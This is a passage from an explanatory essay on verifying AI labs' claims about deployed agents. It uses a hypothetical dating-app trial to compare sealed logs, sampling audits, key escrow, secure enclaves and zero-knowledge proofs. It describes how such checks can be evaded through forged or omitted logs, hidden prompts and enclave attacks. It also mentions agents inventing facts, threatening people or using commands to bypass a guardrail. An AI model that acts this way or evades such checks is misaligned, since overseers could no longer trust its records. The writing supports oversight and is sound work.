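In OpenAI's study, the data on people's jobs came from outside, but the chats came from OpenAI. Anthropic likewise chose the sample for its pilot and ran the analysis itself. Either company could have left out awkward conversations or added invented ones without the researchers noticing, though there is no evidence that either did. Secure hardware doesn't solve this problem, because it can run the same analysis on false records as on real ones. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not stop anyone from submitting fake data.

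Letting outsiders ask new questions makes forgery somewhat harder. To fake DateBench's published table, the team would need only a few plausible numbers. But if outsiders asked how quickly matches replied at three in the morning, or how many changed the subject when the agent suggested meeting, the made-up answers would have to be consistent with one another. A forger could still manage this by having two models chat 1,277 times and running the analysis on the results. Outsiders might detect the forgery if the answers showed a strange pattern, but believable answers would be only weak evidence that the records were real.

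Differential privacy also removes one of the few checks that readers can do themselves. If the team adds noise separately to each model's count and to the total, the counts usually won't add up to the total, even when everyone is honest. Readers could no longer spot a small arithmetic mistake, although noise of 3 would not hide 100 invented cases.

Outsiders could test for missing records by planting some of their own. Suppose checkers open 40 accounts on the dating app, match with DateBench's agents, and mention the same invented band in every chat. Twenty of the accounts give a phone number and 20 refuse. Later the checkers ask the team how many conversations mentioned the band and ended without a number. With ε = 1, the answer would almost always be between 15 and 25 if the records were complete, and an answer of 6 would suggest that the team had dropped failures. A single planted chat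 would be useless, because differential privacy is designed to hide whether any one record is there. The checkers would also have to keep the band's name secret until the team had fixed its set of records, since a team that knew the name could keep those 40 conversations and delete other people's refusals.

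## Can sealed logs show that nothing was altered or left out?

The DateBench team could commit to its set of records before anyone tests them by publishing a hash commitment. A hash function is a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short code, typically 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code, or to work back from a code to a file. If the team publishes the code today and hands over the file next year, anyone can hash the file and compare the result with the published code to tell whether the team has changed it.

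### Anthropic's sealed software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic used hash commitments to support claims about software flaws that it could not yet describe. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used programs. Maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists 15 hashes, each made from a report on a flaw or a program that exploits one. Carlini and colleagues promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. They acknowledged in a footnote that the hashes did not show what was in the files, which "could be empty".

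Anthropic opened a much larger ledger in May. Each entry is the hash of a document that describes one flaw, where it is in the code and how to reproduce it. When the waiting period ends, Anthropic publishes the document so that anyone can hash it and compare the result with the ledger. The rules in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) bar the company from removing a hash, even if it withdraws the finding. The ledger had 7,349 entries by 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

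Once Anthropic has published a document, outsiders can check more than whether it has changed. Because the software is open source, they can follow the document's instructions and see whether the software fails as described. Its maintainers can judge whether the flaw matters. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, had published 34 reports from a related Anthropic scanning service, rejecting 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirming six as minor. Hashes of those reports could have shown whether the text had changed, but the maintainers still would have had to judge whether the findings were useful.

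Outsiders have more trouble checking the dates. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date the company calculated or published the hash. The company also left the ledger unchanged for about three months after launching it, then added entries in bulk. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Claude may well have found these independently, but unless Anthropic published the hash before the fix came out, a sceptic could suspect that Claude had learned of the flaw from the fix.

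The rule against removing hashes let outsiders see how many findings had been dropped. VulnCheck counted 419 withdrawn entries and about 1,650 duplicates, together more than a quarter of the ledger. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders see only a hash and a date, and can't check why it was withdrawn.

The ledger has not settled arguments about totals either. VulnCheck criticised Anthropic because the ledger listed only 217 flaws as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, argues that part of this criticism rests on a misreading of the figures, and notes that companies such as Microsoft can fix flaws in their own software without appearing in the ledger. A hash can show whether a document has been altered, but not whether Anthropic has counted the documents correctly.

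Anthropic can eventually publish its documents because a flaw is much less dangerous once people have installed the fix. But conversations on a dating app stay private, so the DateBench team would have to keep most of its records sealed permanently and show a few to an outside inspector who is allowed to report on them.

### Sealing 1,277 conversations

Hashing does not hide data that is easy to guess. An American phone number has ten digits, so there are at most ten billion of them, and a gaming graphics card can hash them all in seconds. If the team published the hash of each number, anyone could recover the whole list. To prevent this, the team adds a salt, a long random number, to each record before hashing it. Anyone trying to guess the record would then have to guess the salt too, which is impractical if it is long enough. The team reveals a record's salt only to people allowed to check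 that record.

The team could put all 1,277 conversations in one file and publish its hash, but an inspector would then need the whole file to check anything. A Merkle tree avoids this. The team hashes each salted conversation, joins the resulting codes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 639 codes. If a code has no partner, the team pairs it with a copy of itself. Repeating the process leaves 320 codes and, after 11 rounds in total, a single code called the root. The team publishes the root along with the number of conversations.

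To prove that a conversation is in the set, the team gives the inspector the conversation, its salt and the 11 other codes needed to calculate the root. The inspector repeats the calculation and should arrive at the published root. The 11 codes take up about 350 bytes and reveal nothing about the other 1,276 conversations. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work showing that even a log of 80 million events needs a proof of only about 3 kilobytes.

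The root also needs a date that the team can't alter. A timestamping service can sign the root together with the current time, and it receives only the code. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for agent logs, would use timestamps from providers with a special status under EU law, which presumes that such records are intact. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, write their roots to a public blockchain instead, so that two organisations in a dispute don't need to have agreed on a timestamping service beforehand. This cost $2.30 per thousand roots. A log on the team's own website would be cheaper but prove less, because readers would have to trust the team not to replace it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about any log that an operator runs itself.

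### Opening a sample

The team could let readers check its total without showing them any conversations. It would hash the parts of each record separately, with a different salt for the messages, the phone number and a label stating whether the match gave a number. It could then shuffle the records, seal them under a published root hash, and publish all 1,277 labels with their salts. Readers could count the 355 labels that record a number and confirm that the team had not changed any label since publishing the root.

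The labels might have been wrong from the start, so an inspector would compare a sample of them with the conversations. Neither the team nor the inspector should choose the sample, because the team could avoid bad labels and readers might suspect the inspector of colluding with it. The team should therefore announce, when it publishes the root, that a future lottery draw will determine the sample. Anyone could then use a published formula to turn the winning numbers into the list of conversations.

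The team must publish the root before the draw. If the timestamps were private, the team could seal twenty versions of the log, have each one timestamped, wait for the draw and then produce whichever version passed.

If a share p of the records is false and the inspector opens n at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is about 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows how many records he must open for a 95% chance, assuming he recognises every false record he sees.

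| False records in the log | Conversations to open | Share of all 1,277 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 4.6% |
| 1% | 299 | 23% |
| A single record | 1,214 | 95% |

Because the list is finite, 262 openings would be enough in the second row. Each opening exposes at least one match to the inspector, along with any friends, relatives or former partners mentioned in the chat. Finding out whether one record in twenty is false therefore exposes about 59 people. Finding out whether one in a hundred is false exposes about five times as many.

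The inspector can expose fewer people by checking the records a cheating team would be most likely to falsify. A team exaggerating its success would put false records among the 355 conversations labelled as successes. If it hid 64 there (5% of the whole log), opening 16 of the 355 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

These figures assume that the inspector recognises every false record he opens, but some kinds are harder to recognise than others. If the team has mislabelled a conversation, the inspector can see that it contains no phone number. An invented conversation is much harder to spot, given that people in Wen and Li's test could not tell real interviews from fakes. If the inspector recognises only half of the false records, he needs 119 openings instead of 59. If he recognises none, even reading the entire log would not show him whether it is genuine. He would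 have to contact the people in the sample, which brings back the intrusive phone calls, though only 59 of them instead of 187.

### False entries and missing runs

A sealed log may have been false when it was written. A forged set of 1,277 chats would pass every mathematical check once the team had sealed it. Sealing Claude's shop records in Project Vend would have preserved its conversation with the imaginary Sarah. Secure hardware that signs entries as a program runs can make some kinds of fabrication harder.

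Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their recorder by editing, deleting and reordering entries it had already sealed, and it detected every attempt. They say they do not aim to guarantee completeness, meaning that every action is recorded, because an action that never reaches the recorder leaves nothing to detect. *Mandato* promises that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator, but this can apply only to actions that pass through its system.

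*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that no analysis of the team's own log, however clever, can show that nothing was left out. If an agent threatened a match and the team omitted the threat, the log would be identical to one in which no threat occurred, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same conclusion in both cases. Telling them apart requires a record that the team doesn't control. Financial auditors already work this way when they start from a supplier's confirmation and check that the purchase appears in the company's books.

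The dating app has such a record of DateBench's conversations. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the services an agent uses sign a receipt for each action and add it, in encrypted form, to a public log. The agent's operator then can't secretly leave out an action unless every service involved colludes. But a team testing its agents covertly can't ask the app for receipts without revealing the test.

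The matches could also check for themselves. The app could write to everyone who had chatted with the 15 profiles and give each person a link to their own sealed record, with its salt and 11 codes. Anyone whose conversation was missing or altered could complain. If the team had dropped 100 refusals and only one person in twenty checked, there would still be a 99% chance that at least one of the 100 would notice. The app would have to send the letters, because a team that had dropped someone from the log would be unlikely to write to them. Everyone contacted would also learn that their match had been a machine, so this makes most sense for a team that intends to debrief people anyway.

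Certificate Transparency, a system that protects websites from impostors, relies on similar checks. Companies that issue certificates confirming a website's identity record them in public logs, where website owners can look for any they didn't request. Owners can search those logs because certificates are public, whereas each match would need private access to a single record.

Missing trials are a bigger problem than missing conversations, because a team could choose not to start a log for a trial it might later want to hide. It can reduce suspicion by announcing each trial in advance, as drug companies do, and specifying the models, the number of profiles, the dates and the definition of success. If it announces ten trials and reports two, readers will ask about the other eight. The team could still run trials in secret, but a secret failure does little to weaken the evidence if the announced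 trial is new and has to succeed on its own.

Committing log entries throughout a trial makes it harder to drop failures. DateBench's agents held about 213 conversations a day. Publishing a root every night, instead of only at the end, would cut the time the team had to remove refusals from six days to one. Sealing each entry when an agent sends its first message would be better still, because no one yet knows how the conversation will turn out. The team would then have to account for every entry that had no outcome.

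Bindschaedler and colleagues do this automatically by publishing a root for every 100 actions. Each root also covers the previous one, so a missing batch leaves a visible break. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces linking hashes this way to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping. The recorder adds about 48 millionths of a second to each action, which should barely slow the agents down.

### Who holds the log and the key

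A commitment doesn't oblige the team to keep the records or show them to anyone. The team might lose them, go out of business or refuse to open a conversation that the lottery picked. To guard against these problems, the team can put the log in escrow, leaving it with a third party who opens it only under conditions agreed in advance.

Escrow is already common in the software business. A customer who depends on a small supplier may ask it to deposit its source code with an escrow company, which releases the code if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining it. A closer precedent, because it involves personal data, is the rule that companies that register internet domain names must regularly deposit their customers' contact details, so that customers don't lose their domain names if the company fails. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates domain names, pays for a default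 escrow agent. Unlike those customers, who chose to register a domain, DateBench's matches never chose to be in its log.

An escrow agent that could read the log would be another stranger with access to the conversations. The team should therefore encrypt the log and give the key to other people, preferably in pieces. In one standard method, the team picks a parabola whose height at zero is the key, and gives five parties one point each on it. Any three points determine the parabola and therefore the key, while two are consistent with every possible key. The five parties might be the team, the dating app, a university, a privacy charity and the inspector. No single party could prevent the log from being opened, and the team could not open it secretly without help from two of the others.

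If one key opened every record, an inspector who needed to read 59 conversations could read all 1,277. *TRUST* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI services, gives each step of an AI's work its own key, and each auditor receives only the keys for the assigned steps and those immediately before them. Bindschaedler and colleagues also use separate keys, but they calculate them from a key for the whole batch. They warn that anyone who obtains the batch key, for example through a court order, can open every record in the batch. To protect the matches, the DateBench team should generate 1,277 unrelated keys and split each one five ways, which makes 6,385 pieces, a number a computer can easily handle.

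The agreement also has to define when sealed records can be opened. "Reasonable doubt about the result" would be too vague, since someone will always doubt it. The parties could agree to open the random sample routinely, and to open more only if the sample contains a false record or a court orders it. A match should be able to ask for his own record at any time. The team must not be able to cancel the agreement after a bad result.

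Proposals for agent logs offer little practical guidance. *Notarized Agents* leaves key escrow for later, although an owner who loses the key can never read the receipts again. It seems fair for the team to pay the escrow agent, since the team wants people to believe its claim. The team should pay for the whole period in advance so that the escrow agent doesn't have to worry about losing a customer.

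Liability is harder. Escrow agents usually limit what they owe the parties who sign the contract, but a match whose messages leak never signed it. In the EU, he could claim compensation under the GDPR from a party responsible for the leak. A careful escrow agent would insure against 1,277 such claims and add the cost to its fee.

### When someone asks for deletion

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises organisations that deploy agents to protect their logs against tampering. But people in the EU can often require an organisation to erase their data, although there is an exception if erasure would seriously impair research. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) points out that these aims conflict. Making a log harder to alter also makes it harder to remove someone from it, so the most sensitive information ends up in the most permanent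 part of the system. If the operator redacts messages before sealing them, an auditor can't tell what is missing. If the operator encrypts them instead, whoever has the key can still read them, and the party under audit often has the key.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, avoids part of this problem by erasing the encrypted message, keeping its hash, and recording the erasure in the log. An auditor can still confirm that nobody has altered the rest of the log, because each link depends on the hashes and not on the messages. The DateBench team could do the same for a match who wanted to leave, as long as it also destroyed the salt so that nobody could test guesses against the hash. If five parties had pieces of the key, at least three would have to destroy theirs, because the two pieces left would be too few to rebuild the key.

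A dishonest team could hide false records by claiming that the people in them had asked for deletion. If 5% of the log is false, a sample of 59 will contain about three false records on average, so a team that could make this claim about three records after the draw would usually escape detection. Deletion requests should go through the dating app or the escrow agent, who can confirm how many there were and when they arrived. The inspector should also report the gaps ("55 opened, four deleted") instead of quietly drawing replacements.

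### Services that keep no records

The company that supplies the model can provide useful independent evidence. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of requests to its API for up to 30 days, and these may include the full prompts and replies. If one of DateBench's five models came from OpenAI, those logs could have confirmed which model wrote the messages and how many it wrote, but a sceptic would have had to act within a month. Approved customers can choose Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep the text after processing a request.

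Zero data retention makes misuse harder to detect, because some patterns appear only across many requests. In August 2026 OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a system meant to solve this. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how automated programs examine related conversations together while the text stays on servers the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which OpenAI stores the text, encrypted with keys only the customer has. In both versions, OpenAI's staff learn the type and severity of a suspected problem but can't read the conversation. The customer gets the full alert and can decide whether to share more. As an exception, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for human review.

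By late November, OpenAI's documentation had added further exceptions. The company can make a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers, and then keep their content in encrypted logs that people review only if the law requires it. To investigate or prevent severe risks, it can also let staff read content its software has flagged. Anthropic was stricter at first. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it required business customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of retention. It then planned to let some of them keep the data on their own servers.

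Bystanders benefit when fewer companies have their messages, but claims become harder to verify because the only full record may belong to the party making them. Users who make no claims would also be harder to expose. Anthropic could describe the dating-app studio in detail because it could examine the conversations. If the studio had used a model under Private Safety Processing, the supplier might have received an alert and closed the account, but it probably couldn't have told the public that 25,000 people had been chatting with invented personas.

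A supplier could reduce this conflict by keeping a salted hash of each request and reply, with the time and the model's name, and deleting the text. The customer would keep the text and the salts. If an inspector later opened a conversation, the supplier's hash would confirm which model wrote it, and the number of hashes would show whether the customer had left out any requests. OpenAI's announcement does not mention such records. They would be of little use when a lab makes claims about its own model, because the lab would be both supplier and customer.

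## Can secure hardware and cryptographic proofs vouch for what an agent did?

Secure hardware can partly make up for the lack of an independent supplier when a lab makes a claim about its own model. Some processors can run a program in a secure enclave, a protected area whose contents the computer's operator is not meant to read or alter. They can also produce a remote attestation, a signed statement of which program the enclave is running. A lab could put its private records into an enclave and publish only the totals, with an attestation that shows outsiders which program calculated them.

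### How remote attestation works

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the signature depends on secret numbers the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from these numbers. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

A verifier starts by sending the enclave a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before. When the enclave started up, the hardware hashed each layer of its software, from the operating system to the application. Together these hashes are called the measurement. The chip signs the measurement along with the nonce, which shows that the signed statement isn't a copy of an old one. The verifier then builds the program from its published source code and hashes the result. If the hashes match, the enclave is running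 that code.

This comparison works only if the build is reproducible, meaning everyone who builds the program from the same source gets an identical file. Verifiers who lack the skill to build the program themselves can rely on other people's builds, because a single honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substituted program.

The lab also has to tie its result to a particular run. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. A public program f takes a public input x and a secret input s, and produces a result r = f(x, s). The program then requests a signature on its measurement together with the code d = Hash(x, r). Anyone who has x and r can recalculate d. If the lab changes one digit of r, the recalculated code won't match the signed one, and the lab can't sign a new code because it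 doesn't have the key.

For DateBench, s would be the log of 1,277 conversations, and x would be the hash that the team published when it sealed the log. The program would confirm that the log matches the hash. A judging model inside the enclave would then read every conversation and decide, following published instructions, whether it contained a phone number or an agreement to meet. The program would output the two totals and delete the log. Outsiders would know that nobody had adjusted the totals by hand, without any inspector having to read the conversations. They would also know what instructions the model followed in deciding whether "maybe next week" was an agreement, but they would still need to find out how often it misjudged such replies.

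Cryptographic protocols can do a similar job without special chips, though neither method can detect a forged log. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes how such protocols can protect each device's data until it is combined into a sum. That suits a company collecting statistics from millions of phones, but DateBench's team already has all the conversations in one place.

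### Running the agent in the enclave

The team could make forgery harder by running the agents inside the enclave from the first day. The program would open an encrypted connection to the dating app that ended inside the enclave, so the replies could not come from a file on the team's computer. The enclave would have no keyboard, screen or remote login, so staff could not type a reply when a chat was going badly.

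Staff could get around this by logging in to the same profile on a phone. The program should therefore compare the messages the app lists as sent with the ones the program itself sent, and report any difference.

An enclave can also help establish which model wrote the messages. If the model runs inside the enclave, the attestation can include a hash of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If the model runs elsewhere, the program in the enclave can check the certificate of the server it connects to. Jin and colleagues suggest this as a way to prove that the program called the genuine service. But the certificate identifies only the company. A Moonshot customer would have reached a genuine Moonshot server even on days when the company was passing requests to Claude.

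Calling an outside model also exposes the conversation to another company. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, gives the example of an agent that runs in an Amazon enclave but uses Claude. The enclave hides the user's data from Amazon, but Anthropic still receives it. The same would be true of any bystander's messages.

Suppliers can deal with both problems by running the model in an enclave too. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service whose attestation policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting, reports that Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs so that others can trace them to a specific set of weights.

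Jin and colleagues let developers keep their prompts secret by loading them after the hardware has measured the rest of the program. This protects trade secrets but makes it harder to tell what the model wrote itself. If DateBench's staff wrote a hundred chat-up lines into a secret prompt, the attestation would still be valid, and readers would credit the model with the lines. DateBench would have to publish its prompts to rule this out.

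An attestation also doesn't show how many other trials were run. In the design by Trask and colleagues, whoever launches the enclave can switch it off, so a team could stop the trials that were going badly and publish attestations for the rest. Announcing trials in advance would help, as it does with sealed logs. The program could also post a signed notice to a public log every time it started, so readers could ask about trials with no published results.

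### What the working systems have tested

So far, researchers have mostly used enclaves for benchmarks, which involve no bystanders. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system that lets an auditor test a company's model without seeing the model or revealing the test to the company. They used an Amazon enclave to run 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a fairly small model from Meta.

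That enclave could not use a graphics processor, the type of chip that normally runs language models. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor without an enclave. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues give the overhead as 21.7 times, but that figure matches their price for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one.

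Newer graphics processors support enclaves themselves, which removes most of this overhead. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried one in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and AISI. The partners used the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset as public stand-ins for their secrets. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report that the session took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and most of the work was agreeing what to run.

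Google DeepMind tried the method with real confidential data in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a model that has already seen the test questions to a student who peeked at the exam. To keep the model from seeing the questions early, the company ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on Google's cloud, using one Nvidia H100 graphics processor. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested the model with unpublished prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts on harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

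The evaluators still had to trust Google more than the design intends. They could not inspect the proprietary parts of the code, a limit AVERI accepted. Outsiders could not exactly rebuild the operating system, because the build requires private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues disclose these weaknesses and plan to work on them. The weaknesses matter less when Google's partners want to hide test questions from its training staff than they would if Google were trying to prove a claim about its own agents to a suspicious public.

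Jin and colleagues came closest to testing a deployment. They ran an agent based on OpenClaw, an open-source program, in an Amazon enclave with a guardrail, a program that checks the agent's answers for safety or accuracy. The agent called GPT-5.1 over the internet. In simulated attacks, they altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the attestation 100 times and the agent's response 100 times, and verification caught every change. As a demonstration, they also ran the agent as a Telegram bot that people could ask for an attestation during the chat, but they took their measurements on two existing datasets.

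| System | What ran in the enclave | What it was tested on | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trask and colleagues (2024 pilot) | GPT-2 | Five rows of a public dataset | 28 minutes, mostly for people to agree |
| Schnabl and colleagues | Compressed Llama 3.1 | Three benchmarks | 48 times the price of a graphics processor |
| Jin and colleagues | OpenClaw agent and guardrail | Two datasets, plus a Telegram demonstration | 34% slower on average, 18.5 times the hourly price |
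| Trask and colleagues (2026 pilot) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Two private sets of safety prompts | Under 5%, an Nvidia figure that the pilot did not measure |

The 18.5-fold increase is small in absolute terms, raising the server's cost from about 1 cent an hour to 19 cents. Larger models can also run in enclaves with a modest slowdown. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that an enclave slowed GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, by 6.7% in ordinary use. Their company, Tinfoil, sells enclave services. However, the most powerful models typically need more memory than current enclaves can practically provide, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*.

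### Emails that carry a signature

Emails often already carry independent evidence that they came from outside the lab. Most mail providers sign outgoing messages under a standard called DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail). The sender's mail server hashes the text of the message, then signs that hash together with details such as the sender's address and usually the date and subject. The owner of the domain, the part of the address after the "@", publishes the matching public key where anyone can look it up.

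If Ruth Calder, the invented piano tuner, had written from her business's own domain, the signature would show that its mail server had sent exactly that text. The lab could not have forged the signature without the server's private key. The AI Village's agents wrote to charities by email, so any replies probably carried signatures from the charities' mail providers. People have also used DKIM against the wishes of those involved. After WikiLeaks published emails in 2016 from the account of John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, outsiders used the signatures to confirm that some were genuine.

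Changing a single word of an email invalidates its signature, so readers can't use the signature to check a redacted copy. Domain owners also replace their keys from time to time, so the lab should save the public key when the email arrives and have an outsider confirm the date. If an old private key later leaks, anyone can forge emails that appear to date from when it was in use.

### Hiding the address

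A zero-knowledge proof can solve the redaction problem by showing that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. For Ruth's email, the domain, its public key and a list of checks would be public, while the email and its signature would stay private. The lab's software would prove that the signature is valid under that key, that the sender's address ends in that domain, and that the signed text contains "£70". A reader's computer could check the proof without receiving her full email address or the rest of the message, including what Ruth wrote about her husband's dialysis.

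To make such a proof, the software rewrites the checks as a long list of equations in which the characters of the email are among the unknowns. In a common type of proof, it then combines the equations so that they all hold only if two polynomials (expressions like 3x² + 5x + 1) are identical. Two different polynomials of degree one million can have the same value at no more than a million points. The proof compares them at one random point out of about 10⁷⁶, so a lab without a valid email would have almost no chance of passing. The software also mixes random numbers into the polynomials so that their values at that point reveal nothing about the email.

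A lab that wanted to count senders would also have to show that its proofs were about different addresses. It could commit in advance to one secret number and make each proof output a hash of that number combined with the sender's address. Two emails from the same address would give the same hash. Like a salt, the secret number would stop readers from testing guessed addresses against the hashes.

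Revealing the domain is not always safe. If the lab proves that an email came from Gmail, the sender is hidden among more than a billion accounts, but the lab could have opened the account itself. An email from Ruth's own domain is much better evidence, but the domain identifies her. The lab could instead prove that the domain appears on a published list, such as a piano tuners' association's list of members' websites, without revealing which one. With several hundred tuners on the list, Ruth would be fairly hard to pick out unless her price identified her.

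### Encrypted web sessions

Dating apps don't usually sign messages in a way that outsiders can check. When a browser connects to a website, they agree on secret keys that encrypt and authenticate everything they exchange. Because the browser has the same keys as the website, its user could forge the website's replies, so a saved copy of the session doesn't prove to anyone else what the website sent.

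TLSNotary and similar systems get round this by involving a third party, the notary, during the session. The user's computer and the notary each have only part of the keys, so they must work together to send requests and authenticate replies. The user can't forge a reply alone, and the notary never sees the text. Afterwards the notary signs a commitment to the session. The user can then reveal selected parts of the session, or use a zero-knowledge proof to prove a fact about a part that stays hidden.

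DateBench's team could log in to each of its 15 profiles through such a system. For a typical profile, the team could reveal that the app listed 85 conversations and prove that 24 of them contained a ten-digit number sent by the match, while hiding everything else, including the names and the numbers themselves. This would be better evidence than the team's own log because the data would come from the app. The team also couldn't leave out a refusal that the app still listed.

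However, many dating apps let users "unmatch" someone, which removes the conversation. To limit these losses, the team would have to repeat the process at least every night. The notary would also have to be independent, because a user and a notary who combined their parts of the keys could forge any session.

### Proving what the model computed

With zero-knowledge proofs, a lab could in principle also prove which model produced a particular reply, without anyone having to trust a chip maker. The lab would publish a commitment to the model's weights, then prove that those weights produced the reply while keeping both the weights and the conversation secret.

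The main obstacle to cryptographic proofs is the time they take to generate. In 2024, zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. If one run covered each conversation, proving DateBench's 1,277 conversations would take up to 13 days on one machine, and the models now used as agents are often much larger. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes such proofs as historically many orders of magnitude slower than running the model, but reports that researchers have been closing the gap over the past two years and that real-time proofs for frontier models are increasingly plausible in the coming years. Until then, an enclave is far faster, slowing a large model by about 7%.

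A checker could also run the model again on the same input and compare the replies. The results can differ slightly even when everyone is honest, for instance because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order. Researchers have built a prototype that handles these differences, but the checker still needs the conversation, so the comparison would have to run in an enclave to keep the conversation private.

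### Attacks on enclaves

Researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a server can break its enclaves cheaply. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that records encrypted data on its way to the server's memory. The researchers built it for under $1,000 using equipment available second-hand, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. The processors they attacked always produce the same encrypted output for the same data at the same memory address, so the researchers could recognise repeated values and work out secret keys.

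With a key from a fully updated Intel machine, researchers could sign false attestations for programs that had no protection. They also passed Nvidia's check by presenting an attestation from a different computer. Another attack from 2025, Battering RAM, extracts secrets by making several memory addresses refer to the same physical location.

The manufacturers consider physical attacks out of scope for these enclaves. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption in existing chips with an update. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access. This objection is especially serious for deployment claims, because the lab is the party outsiders distrust, and a lab with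 its own server could secretly forge the attestation.

One response is to check who has physical control of the machine. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a scheme in which a cloud company signs a certificate for the identity number of each of its chips. The verifier compares that number with the one in the attestation, which takes about 5 milliseconds. This would probably be enough for DateBench, whose team presumably can't get into an Amazon data centre to tamper with the hardware. It would not stop Amazon from attacking its own machines, so if Google wanted to prove a claim about its own agents this way, it would have to run them on a competitor's cloud.

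Verifiers also have to trust the chip maker, which certifies the keys and supplies some software that outsiders can't rebuild. Trask and colleagues think the risk is acceptable if the chip maker and the cloud company have little reason to collude, and point out that this software is the same for every customer. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with enclaves, but she is concerned with treaties between states. Intel seems to have little reason to risk its reputation to improve the results of a dating experiment.

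Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same calculation on chips from several manufacturers, so that verifiers can choose which to trust. A forger would have to break all of the chips to fool a verifier who required the results to agree. But someone who wanted to read the conversations would only have to break one, so using more kinds of chip would also put bystanders' privacy at greater risk.

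Flaws in the program are probably a more common problem than either of these. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a security review that found 28 issues, eight of them severe, in a system that summarises private messages in enclaves. The system loaded some settings after the hardware took its measurement, so an insider at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have used them to run hostile code while the attestation remained valid. The attestations also lacked a nonce, so an attacker who broke into one enclave could have reused its attestation indefinitely. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 issues fully and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed.

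Agents make such flaws more dangerous because many can run commands. Jin and colleagues warn that an agent could use commands to bypass the guardrail inside the enclave. They suggest letting developers add only prompts, not code. DateBench's team should also keep the program that counts phone numbers out of the agents' reach.

### Real accounts and independent people

Even a flawless proof shows only that a message came from a genuine account. The account may belong to a friend of the team who had agreed to hand over a phone number, or to another bot.

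Proof-of-personhood systems try to exclude bots. World, a project that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises and gives each person one digital credential. The holder can use a zero-knowledge proof to show they have a credential without revealing which one. The proof includes a code that lets a service recognise a second attempt by the same holder. A dating app could accept this credential, or ask for a video selfie or identity document. It could then tell a checker only how many of the 1,277 matches had passed.

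People can get around these checks by selling or lending their credentials, and someone who passed a check last year may now let an AI assistant write their messages. It would also be unreasonable to make bystanders scan their eyes so that a lab could prove a claim about its agents. So the checker would have to rely on whatever the app had already collected, and many matches might never have been checked.

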